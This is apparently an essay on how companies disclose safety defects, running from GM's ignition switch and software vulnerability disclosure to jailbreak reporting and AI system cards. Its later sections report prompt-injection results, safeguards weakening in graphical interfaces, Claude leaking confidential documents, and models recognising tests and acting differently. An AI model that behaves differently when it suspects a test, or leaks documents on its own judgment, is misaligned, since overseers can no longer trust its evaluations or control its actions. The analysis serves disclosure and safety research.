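If the reporting period began with the vice presidents' decision on Friday, 31 January, GM reported the defect on the fifth working day and was on time. The U.S. Attorney's Office instead put the delay at about 20 months, because "certain GM personnel knew" of the danger by the spring of 2012. One could also argue that the period began in 2007, when people outside GM had identified the danger. Some GM employees understood by 2001 that turning the switch to Accessory would disable the airbags, though the engineers dealing with the stalls apparently did not think of this.

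The company had most of the facts for years, but they were spread across departments. Some engineers knew that the switch slipped, lawyers knew about the crashes, and the engineer who had approved the redesign told investigators that there had been no relevant change. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up. He also called the question of who had made the decisions "impenetrable", according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). One of the habits involved was what staff called the "GM nod", which meant agreeing on a plan in a meeting and then doing nothing, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

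The Center for Auto Safety (2014) thought this account far too lenient and told Valukas that his report amounted to a "corporate defense against criminal charges". It pointed to 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled models that GM had reported to NHTSA. These claims presumably include crashes with many different causes, so they don't prove that anyone had identified the switch as the problem, but they suggest that both GM and NHTSA had plenty of reason to investigate further.

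A deadline that starts with a formal determination gives a company a reason to delay making one. The determination brings a costly recall, bad publicity and lawsuits, while another month of study does the company little harm. In December 2013 the director of GM's recall process argued against rushing a decision when GM could not yet repair customers' cars. The argument has some merit, because a warning without a repair can frighten people. But drivers could have taken the extra weight off their keys or used another car while they waited.

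GM had also taught employees to avoid the words needed for a defect determination. A 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA attached to its order, listed "defect", "safety", "dangerous" and "problem" among the words to avoid. Engineers could write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The presentation's advice to give precise measurements and follow up on risks was good, but a manager who read only the approved wording could easily miss that a colleague considered a car unsafe.

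### What a company should have known

The law can treat a company as knowing about a defect even if the company never formally determined that one existed. What employees learn in their jobs can generally count as the company's own actual knowledge, whether or not a committee has voted. The law can also hold a company to constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known from the evidence it had. In 1983, in a separate case against GM over brakes, a federal court held that the duty to notify owners arises when a carmaker determines, or should have determined, that a safety defect exists, so a carmaker can't avoid the duty by declining to reach a conclusion.

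Prosecutors accused GM of concealing the switch defect "willfully and knowingly", so the criminal case depended on what the company actually knew. The concealment charge therefore began in the spring of 2012 and excluded the longer period in which GM failed to put its evidence together. Constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known, covers such neglect better, but a court usually applies it years later, when people have already been hurt and the pattern looks more obvious than it did at the time.

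NHTSA's order tried to change what GM did before it determined that a defect existed. GM could no longer postpone a recall decision on the grounds that it had not found the precise cause or a remedy. For a year, it also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue under consideration for cars already on the road. The list was a clever solution because GM had to include issues that nobody had yet decided were defects.

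### The same problem inside an AI developer

Suppose a developer's test team finds that a safeguard for suicidal users works less well after 50 turns, and treats this as something to improve in the next model. Support staff receive a dozen complaints from families and file them under "unhelpful replies". Researchers studying why safety training fades in long conversations never see the complaints. An engineer then improves a classifier without recording a new version, so nobody knows why the complaints fall.

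Everyone in this example could truthfully deny knowing that the safeguard was failing vulnerable users. But the developer should have known, because a short meeting between the three groups would have revealed the pattern. The developer would also have less excuse than GM, because it can rerun a test in hours and, where its privacy rules allow, search its conversation records for similar cases.

A better internal rule would start the deadline when there is evidence of a defect. For example, if a safeguard fails twice as often in some condition as it normally does, the result could automatically open a dated file. A named person would then have 30 days to issue a notice or record why none was needed. The numbers are arbitrary, but the developer should set them in advance, or staff could avoid the deadline by never opening a file. Laws that set reporting deadlines for AI developers also have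 to specify what triggers them. Every change to a safeguard needs a new version number, even if it is an improvement.

### Where a safeguard differs from a switch

An ignition switch either meets a torque specification or doesn't. GM could identify the cars that might contain the bad part, and replacing the part removed the defect. A safeguard that weakens gradually over a conversation, as in Salmani and Lewis's tests, has no clear point at which it becomes defective. Every safeguard also fails sometimes, so a duty to report any "defect" could apply to every model on the day of its release. Letting developers define the term themselves might leave no models covered.

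Developers could set a specification before release, such as a maximum failure rate at 100 turns, but failing to meet it would be evidence against them. GM's outside lawyers advised it to settle the Georgia case partly because the switch "did not meet GM's own torque specifications". Developers might therefore prefer not to set a specification, so a regulator or standards body would probably have to require one.

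There may also be no complete fix. Retraining could make long conversations safer but still less safe than short ones, so the developer might have to keep its warning in place for as long as it offers the product. But the developer doesn't have to wait for owners to visit a dealer. It can update a model on its own servers for everyone at once, or limit the length of conversations while it works on an improvement. It can't do either for copies people have already downloaded.

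## Software vulnerabilities and the risk that a notice helps attackers

A carmaker can put off its reporting deadline by not deciding that a defect exists. Software companies find this harder, because their deadline usually starts when an outsider tells them about a flaw, and the outsider can publish it if they do nothing. But a notice that helps customers protect their computers may also help attackers break into them, so security researchers have had to work out how much to publish and when.

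### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first tells the company that can fix it, known as the vendor, and tells the public after a fix or a deadline. Researchers can do this alone or ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, a case goes roughly like this:

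1. A researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC tries to confirm the flaw. It may turn down a valid report if the flaw is minor or its staff lack time.
3. If it accepts the case, it tries to contact the vendor and passes on the report.
4. It plans to publish a note 45 days after that first attempt, or on another date that it negotiates.

The 45-day wait before publication applies whether or not a fix exists. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the wait would probably be shorter if attackers were already using the flaw, and would be longer if the fix required changing a technical standard. CERT/CC tells vendors its publication plans in advance and posts their statements even when they disagree with its assessment. It considers 45 days tough for a large organisation, but it has also found that without responsible disclosure, people who discover flaws often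 feel they have to publish them to make the vendor act.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits 30 days after the fix before it publishes the details, so that people can install it. A fix on day 85, for example, means publication on day 115. If there is no fix by day 90, the team normally publishes the details then, although a vendor that is nearly ready can get 14 more days. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

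For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when a flaw would be disclosed, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team later set 90-day deadlines, and by July 2025 it had applied them to 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of those without a fix. The deadlines probably explain much of the improvement, but the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors delaying work on other people's reports.

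### Announcing a flaw without describing it

A vendor's fix may have to pass through another company before it reaches anyone's device. A chip maker can repair its driver, for instance, but phone makers then have to include the repair in their own updates. Willis (2025) announced a Project Zero trial meant to shorten the delay this causes. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It withholds technical details and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw.

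The trial was still running in November 2026. One entry on Google Project Zero's tracker lists a flaw in Apple's "Image Codecs", which the team reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. An attacker learns very little from this, since all complex software has flaws.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier liked the pressure the trial put on vendors but worried that notices with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. However, five of the six flaws on the tracker that were past their deadlines in early November 2026 were in Google's own Pixel phones or Android.

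It is hard to tell whether the trial has shortened the delay, because for most fixes the tracker lists the date they first protected a user's device as "unknown". But a similar tracker for AI safeguards would be useful even if it didn't speed up fixes, because a dated public entry would establish when a developer learned of a weakness. Establishing this at General Motors took years of litigation and investigation.

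### The EU's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected hardware and software to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and about severe security incidents. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours (*Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For an incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

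Makers file these reports on an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The platform opened on schedule, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an unofficial guide. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty to report covers products already on the market, even ones the maker no longer supports, but depends on what the maker knows. According to the European Commission, the reports go to national response teams, which in exceptional cases can delay sharing them with teams in other countries. The public doesn't automatically see the reports.

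Another law firm, Skadden, predicts in *Get Ready* (2026) that the duty may also increase pressure on companies to fix flaws and tell customers about them. The duty has applied for less than three months, so it is too early to know. The Act's other main obligations, including security assessments for new products, apply from 11 December 2027.

The staged deadlines would suit AI developers. A company can't explain within a day why a safeguard failed, but it can state which product is affected and whether people are already being hurt. It can then correct or complete that account three days later without delaying the warning.

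### Evidence on fixes and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) provides the best-known evidence that disclosure speeds up fixes. It combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. Once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Disclosure was not random, so other differences between flaws may explain part of the effect. A disclosure deadline should also give vendors a reason to act before the flaw is public, and Project Zero's record suggests that it does.

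A press release on TMCnet (2020) describes a study by Kenna Security, a company that sells vulnerability management, and the Cyentia Institute. They examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited and found that publishing exploit code, meaning a working attack, before a fix existed did not make companies fix the problem more urgently. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, who studied the disclosure of flaws rather than the release of exploits. Perhaps most of the pressure on a vendor comes from the public knowing about the flaw, in which case publishing a working attack adds danger without making the fix arrive much sooner.

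Attackers also react to disclosure. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They took malicious files that exploited known flaws and searched old download records to see which files had been circulating before the flaws were public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

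The upper end of that range probably exaggerates the effect. Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks before disclosure by counting downloads of malicious files, and attacks after disclosure by counting antivirus detections. Antivirus companies often learn what to look for only when a flaw becomes public, so better detection may account for some of the rise. The sample also includes only flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which may attract more attacks than most. Still, a rise of several orders of magnitude is hard to explain by measurement alone.

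Before disclosure, attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 computers each. While the flaws were secret, a small number of targets were exposed for most of a year without knowing it. Publication alerted new attackers to the flaws, which put many more people at risk. Whether publication is worth it depends largely on how quickly those people can protect themselves.

Project Zero argues that its disclosures of unfixed flaws have little short-term effect on attackers, because its reports normally describe only one part of an attack. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. The team is assessing its own policy, but its argument is plausible for the kind of flaws it studies.

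### Can AI developers fix weaknesses as quickly?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers should not simply adopt the security community's preference for publication. Publishing helps attackers if they can use the information and would not have learned it anyway. It helps defenders if it leads to a remedy that works and reaches the people who need it. Software flaws often have such a remedy, because a vendor can write one fix and send it to everyone. Many dangers from AI do not, since no update can stop people from believing a convincing fake voice, for example.

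Their argument was about AI research in general. It is weaker for models that run on a developer's own servers, because an update reaches everyone at once. It is also weaker for flaws that users can avoid without a fix. It is much stronger for models that people have already downloaded.

People also disagree about how hard it is to repair a safeguard on a hosted model. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

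Developers can probably block many individual jailbreaks quickly. But research has found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. If there are that many, fixing one protects people less than patching a software vulnerability would. Publishing one would also help a determined attacker less than publishing a software vulnerability, because the attacker could more easily find another jailbreak alone.

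Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws does not apply well to jailbreaks, because it relies on the work an attacker still has to do to turn a bug report into an attack. A person with no technical skill may be able to use a jailbreak just by copying text, so publishing the exact text could help many people who would never have found it themselves.

### How much detail to publish

A developer can disclose a weakness at increasing levels of detail: that it exists, the conditions under which it appears, how large it is, and the technique for exploiting it. A reasonable rule is to publish each further level if it would help users avoid more harm than it would cause through misuse.

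Suppose a chatbot's safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. To use invented numbers, 200,000 people in distress have such conversations each month, and the weakness contributes to a serious harm for 20 of them. If a notice leads a tenth of the 200,000 to start a new conversation or look for help elsewhere, it prevents two harms a month.

Suppose the same notice also gives 50 people a month who want to misuse the chatbot an idea they would not otherwise have had, and one in 1,000 of them goes on to cause a serious harm. That adds 0.05 harms a month. The notice is worth publishing unless the average harm from misuse is more than 40 times as bad as the average harm the notice prevents.

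The developer can repeat the estimate for each level. Each row below counts only what the extra detail changes:

| Detail | Harms avoided per month | Harms added per month | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has a weakness | 0 | 0 | Only with the next level |
| It appears in long conversations | 2 | 0.05 | Yes |
| The failure rate rises from 1% to 5% after 50 turns | 1 | 0.02 | Yes |
| The exact messages that make the safeguard fail | 0 | 0.5 | No |

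The failure rate is useful mainly because deployers can use it to decide where to limit a conversation. The first row shows why a developer should not apply the rule too literally. Announcing only that a weakness exists gives users nothing to act on, so a developer that stopped at the first level with no benefit would never publish the second level, which is useful. The developer should also consider combinations of levels.

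Someone who finds an exact bypass should tell the developer privately instead of publishing it. Suppose the bypass gets past a filter on weapons questions, and 400 people a month would use it if it were published. If one in 2,000 of them caused a serious harm, publication would add 0.2 serious harms a month, and each could have many victims. Ordinary users would gain nothing, because they can't repair the filter and weren't trying to get past it. Even after the developer fixes the problem, publication could be dangerous if the same bypass still works on other companies' models.

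Sometimes a notice can't name the condition under which a safeguard fails without also revealing how to exploit it. For example, if a filter is off in one product, naming that product shows attackers how to avoid the filter, so the developer has to fix it before publishing the notice.

The rule has two weaknesses. It favours secrecy because it leaves out the pressure to fix flaws, which Arora and colleagues found to be substantial. It also relies on guesses by a developer that may want to avoid bad publicity and can make almost any notice look too dangerous by raising its estimate of misuse. A fixed deadline helps with both problems, especially if the developer needs an outside body's agreement to extend it.

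### Telling different people different things

The benefits and risks also depend on who receives the information. Instead of giving everyone the same notice, a developer could divide it up as follows:

| Recipient | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can fix the weakness | Everything, including the technique | Immediately |
| Government testers and other affected developers | The technique and its effect, in confidence | Once the developer has confirmed the weakness |
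| Deployers | The condition, its size and a workaround | Immediately if ordinary users are at risk; otherwise after a fix or deadline |
| Users and the public | The condition and its size in plain words, and what to do | The same as for deployers |
| Outside researchers | Enough about the technique to study defences | After the affected developers have fixed it |

Deployers and the public get notices at the same time because a popular model may have thousands of deployers, and a warning sent to all of them would not stay secret for long. A developer could still tell a few large deployers earlier, such as a hospital system that has to change its software. Redaction in risk reports also withholds from the public some information that others may see, which matters for cases like Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic.

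Security organisations disagree about how many people should learn of a vulnerability before it is made public. CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, which often includes vendors whose products are not affected. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with anyone but the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to a greater risk of leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Project Zero's approach is probably safer for a flaw in one company's model, but a jailbreak that affects several companies calls for CERT/CC's approach.

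### Reporting channels for AI flaws

Disclosure works only if the person who finds a weakness can reach someone who will deal with it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every affected company. FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and others released in 2026, is an early version of this infrastructure and can send reports into CERT/CC's existing process.

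In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the channels for reporting jailbreaks were still badly lacking. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either had no disclosure programme or excluded jailbreaks from it. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

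OpenAI and Anthropic paid people to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. It was also unclear whether someone who found a jailbreak affecting several companies could tell the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is necessary until a fix is ready, but they think these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

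Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this pressure explains why the programme is so much more open than the weapons programme.

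Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish the criteria they use to grade severity, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Harmful outputs and full prompts would remain secret. Later, an independent clearinghouse could grade each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and publish statistics on how long fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are testers themselves and would benefit from such a system, but the researchers who pushed for coordinated disclosure in software also stood to benefit from it.

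A clearinghouse would also need developers to cooperate, and they may have legal reasons not to. A written record that a company knew about a jailbreak could help someone who later sues it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this may be one reason companies leave reports unanswered. A publication deadline would give companies less reason to ignore a report, since the weakness would become public anyway.

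Developers already share some information under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member reaches the rest. The agreement also doesn't help deployers and users, who aren't members.

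### The encryption announcement of December 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption during tests of models they had not yet released. These are flaws in mathematics rather than in an AI safeguard, but the companies faced the same choice about how much to reveal. They told the US government privately, and government agencies issued the first public warnings.

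On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies jointly announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The statements are compatible, since a serious threat need not be immediate, but together they were confusing. Experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

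Nobody officially named the affected methods, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected outsiders' guesses. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on today's web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted people to remove that a particular family was at risk. Meanwhile, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

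In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the weaknesses existed, said there was no immediate threat to the public, and ruled out any effect on the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which should also resist future quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards faster and planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected methods or publish how they had found the weaknesses.

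By the rule above, withholding the technique was clearly right. Organisations can take years to replace their encryption, and knowing the mathematics of an attack would not help most of them do it faster. It was also reasonable to publish more than the existence of a flaw, because people could act on the advice to switch standards. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had given much more detail about attacks on two other encryption methods. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use, so the details posed little risk.

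It is less clear whether the companies should have named the affected methods. Naming them would have helped organisations decide which systems to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. Withholding the names gave less protection than it might have, because experts had already used the NSA's advice to narrow down the possibilities. It also risked causing panic, which Soghoian worried would lead to a rushed changeover. Rushed changeovers are more expensive than planned ones and can take important systems offline.

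The companies probably could have avoided some of the confusion by publishing their statement on 2 December, alongside the government's. Nothing in it would have been more dangerous three days earlier. They also said they had reported their discoveries "promptly" but withheld the exact dates, so nobody outside the companies can check how long they waited. The dates might give rivals some idea of how fast the models are improving, but they would be of little use to someone attacking encryption.

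## What model cards and system cards say about weak conditions

AI developers have no standard counterpart to a boxed warning, a recall notice or a security advisory. They put most of what they disclose about a model's weaknesses in a model card or system card, which they usually publish with the model. Recent cards from the largest developers contain much useful information about failure conditions, but a customer may have to search hundreds of pages for it, and it often comes without advice.

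### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a short document covering its intended uses, test results and ethical considerations. The card would also list "factors" that might affect how well the model worked, such as the people it was used on, the equipment and the surroundings. For example, a face detector might do worse on some skin tones, with a certain camera or in poor light. Developers would report results separately for each factor instead of giving only an overall score. For a chatbot's safeguards, the relevant factors would include conversation length and the product the chatbot is part of.

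A model card describes the model, but customers use a whole product, with filters, tools and an interface. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk depends on the data, the model and the product together. Meta has published 22 system cards, mostly explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for much more technical documents about new models. Google mainly publishes model cards and separate safety guides for developers, while Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". There is no common format, so a customer comparing two companies' models may find that the companies tested different things in different ways.

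The cards have also become very long. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long, with topics ranging from virology to how the model runs a simulated vending business. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog review of a later Anthropic card, deals with the length by focusing on what is new. The review still has 37 sections, including one noting that the training summary has not meaningfully changed.

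Few deployers have time to do this for every release. The Opus 4.6 card opens with a changelog, but it lists only changes to the card itself, unlike the dated list of changes on a US drug label. One entry corrects a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, and none mentions a change to the safeguards.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a card that developers would update throughout a system's life. Each safety hazard would get an identifier, as software vulnerabilities do, so a deployer could check whether a fix applied to its version. This would be an improvement, but the proposal is mainly about flaws that have been fixed, and weaknesses without a complete fix would need identifiers too.

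### What studies of the cards have found

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares the requirements in AI ethics guidelines with what developers write in model cards. It lists 43 requirements drawn from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten model cards, and records which of these documents cover each one.

All ten cards explained something about the quality of the model's data, training or test results. None explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, although the 2019 proposal had a section for this. Only one described measures to make the model more robust or less harmful. But four of the five cards that earlier studies had praised gave users advice on reducing risk.

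Those five came from a pool of 22 praised cards, and the other five belonged to models that were popular in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The sample should therefore be somewhat better than average. But it has only ten cards, and the models include a speech recogniser and an image generator, which need very different safeguards. The study also recorded only whether a card mentioned a topic, so a single vague sentence could count as much as a full set of results. It is decent evidence that developers of downloadable models often skip failure conditions, but it provides little evidence about the cards of the major chatbots.

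Many shared models have even less documentation. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that Hugging Face had more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and that over half of its repositories had incomplete documentation. Most of these models probably have very few users, but the gap is serious for the popular ones, because the model card may be the developer's only chance to warn people who download them.

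### Which conditions recent cards cover

Anthropic and OpenAI publish much more about failure conditions than the developers in that study. The table gives examples from Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and from OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Condition | Example of a published result | What a deployer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Anthropic: over several turns, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations | Add checks on the topics that got worse |
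| Conversation length | OpenAI: the share of Astra's individual messages that complied with policy in simulated mental-health conversations | Little, because it counts messages rather than conversations |
| Language | Anthropic: Opus 4.6's accuracy on factual questions in 12 languages | Little, because accuracy doesn't show how well the model refuses harmful requests |
| Product | OpenAI: the monitor for Astra's agents doesn't run in the Chat Completions API | Choose another interface |
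| Tool use | Anthropic: Opus 4.6's refusals of malicious coding requests, with and without extra instructions | Add similar instructions to its own coding agent |
| Fine-tuning | Anthropic: a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was better than Opus 5 at running a simulated influence campaign | Little, because it doesn't show how much a customer's own training would weaken the safeguards |

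Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can undo some of its safety training. This matters most for downloadable models, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer can't monitor the result. A useful card for such a model would give refusal rates before and after typical fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmless data.

The result for coding agents is the most useful in the table. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the tools of Claude Code, its coding product, and ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each. The model refused 83.2% of the time. Anthropic then added instructions to the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before the user's request) and a reminder to consider whether each file it opened was malicious. Refusals rose to 99.59%, so failures fell from about 82 to two. Claude Code includes both measures. A company that builds its own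 coding agent on the same model doesn't automatically get them, so its agent's refusal rate may start out much closer to 83.2%.

Some of the most practical information is easy to miss. Customers can set how much effort Opus 4.6 puts into a task, and many will choose "low" to save time and money. Anthropic mentions on page 114, in a passage about an automated audit, that the low setting made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. So did turning off extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at greater length before it answers. Anthropic doesn't say in that passage how large either effect was. A deployer could change these settings in a minute, and a warning next to them in the product documentation would reach far more of the people who need it.

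Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable with extended thinking in one test. The research company Gray Swan tried to trick the model in 19 scenarios with instructions planted in outside material, making up to 100 attempts in each. The attacks succeeded in 21.7% of cases with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. Earlier Claude models had shown the opposite pattern, and so did several of Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not work out the cause because it could not see the test scenarios. It was right to publish the result, but 19 scenarios are too few to justify turning off extended thinking.

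Customers also need to know which safeguards were running during a test. When Opus 4.6 was tested in a web browser, planted instructions succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%) with the updated safeguards and one (0.26%) with the previous ones. That difference could easily be chance, and the updated safeguards raised about one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use. Reporting all of these figures lets customers judge the trade-off.

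Test results are harder to interpret when a card covers two products. For its September 2026 release, Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use directly. Most people get Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so the results may make Fable 5.1 look less safe in those fields than it is.

### Claude and the graphical interface

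In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse when operating a computer through its graphical interface, by clicking on windows and buttons, than in ordinary text conversations. This is one of the clearest disclosures of a failure condition in these cards.

The finding came from an automated audit, in which one AI model plays the user and tries to get another to misbehave. The main audit gave the auditor several hundred scenarios. In a small pilot alongside it, the auditor could also give Claude access to an isolated computer with a word processor, a spreadsheet and other common programs. Claude then helped with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one spreadsheet it wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas, and in another case it helped with the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a violent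 gang.

Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical user interfaces). It stated this failure condition well, naming the models, the circumstance and the safeguard. It also acknowledged that Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had behaved similarly. But it gave no rate for the pilot and did not say how many attempts the auditor had made. It also left the pilot out of the main audit's scores, so the overall result, in which Opus 4.6 looked about as safe as Opus 4.5, did not reflect the weakness.

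In another test in the card, Opus 4.6 refused about 88% of harmful tasks when it had tools for using a computer. It refused 99.3% of harmful requests in a separate coding test. The two tests used different requests, so the numbers don't show how much of the gap was due to the interface. To measure this, Anthropic could have made the same requests in a text conversation and on a simulated desktop, and published both refusal rates.

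The section about the pilot contains no advice for deployers. The summary of the audit two pages later contains clear advice, but about a different problem. Claude had occasionally leaked confidential documents when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing, so Anthropic recommended against giving it powerful tools where it might find such evidence. On a drug label, that would be a contraindication. Anthropic could have given equally simple advice about agents that use graphical interfaces, for example to limit who can use these agents and to check the files they produce as well as their replies.

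The finding reappeared on 10 February in a report on sabotage, which Anthropic defines as harmful actions that a model takes largely on its own. Anthropic had excluded deliberate misuse by people from the report's scope, so the report was an odd place for a warning about misuse, but the press noticed the finding there. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quoted it from the report and described it as a vulnerability in "certain computer use settings". Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included it in a list of evidence about whether Claude had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic concluded that Claude very probably did not. The list doesn't address whether a deployer should let customers use Claude on a desktop.

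The summary is also milder than the full account. In the list that Anthropic reused in its later reports, Claude had supported chemical weapon development "in small ways", while the full account mentions detailed instructions. Both descriptions may be fair, because instructions for such an old weapon may add little to what is already public. But someone who read only the summary would probably imagine something less serious.

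Anthropic published the finding when it released Opus 4.6, so that model's customers could read it from the start. Customers of Opus 4.5 had already been exposed to the weakness and had less reason to read the card for a newer model. The card describes the tests as newly developed but gives no date for the pilot.

People who want to misuse Claude could learn from the disclosure to try putting their requests into a spreadsheet. The danger was probably small because Anthropic also used classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The audit examined the model without such outside safeguards, so a deployer can't tell from the finding how often a real customer would have received the dangerous spreadsheet.

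### What tests before release can't show

Even a perfectly organised card would miss some failures because they are too rare. Anthropic calculated its audit scores from around 100,000 queries and warned that this was certain to miss some very rare failures. Suppose that a safeguard fails once in a million queries, independently each time. The chance of seeing at least one failure in the audit is

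1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A product that handled ten million similar queries a day would have about ten failures daily. Because the auditor deliberately looked for trouble, the audit would probably find some failures sooner than a random sample of ordinary use would. But it could miss a condition that nobody had thought to include.

A harder problem is that models often suspect they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

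A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. When AISI examined an early version of Opus 4.6, the model brought up the possibility of a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for random guessing.

Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns representing test awareness in Opus 4.6 to estimate how much that awareness had affected the results. It concluded that the awareness probably reduced bad behaviour a little during tests, especially cooperation with misuse. If so, real users of a graphical interface might get harmful help somewhat more often than the auditor did. Anthropic still expected that a version of the model much less likely to suspect a test would behave only slightly worse than the published results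 suggested.

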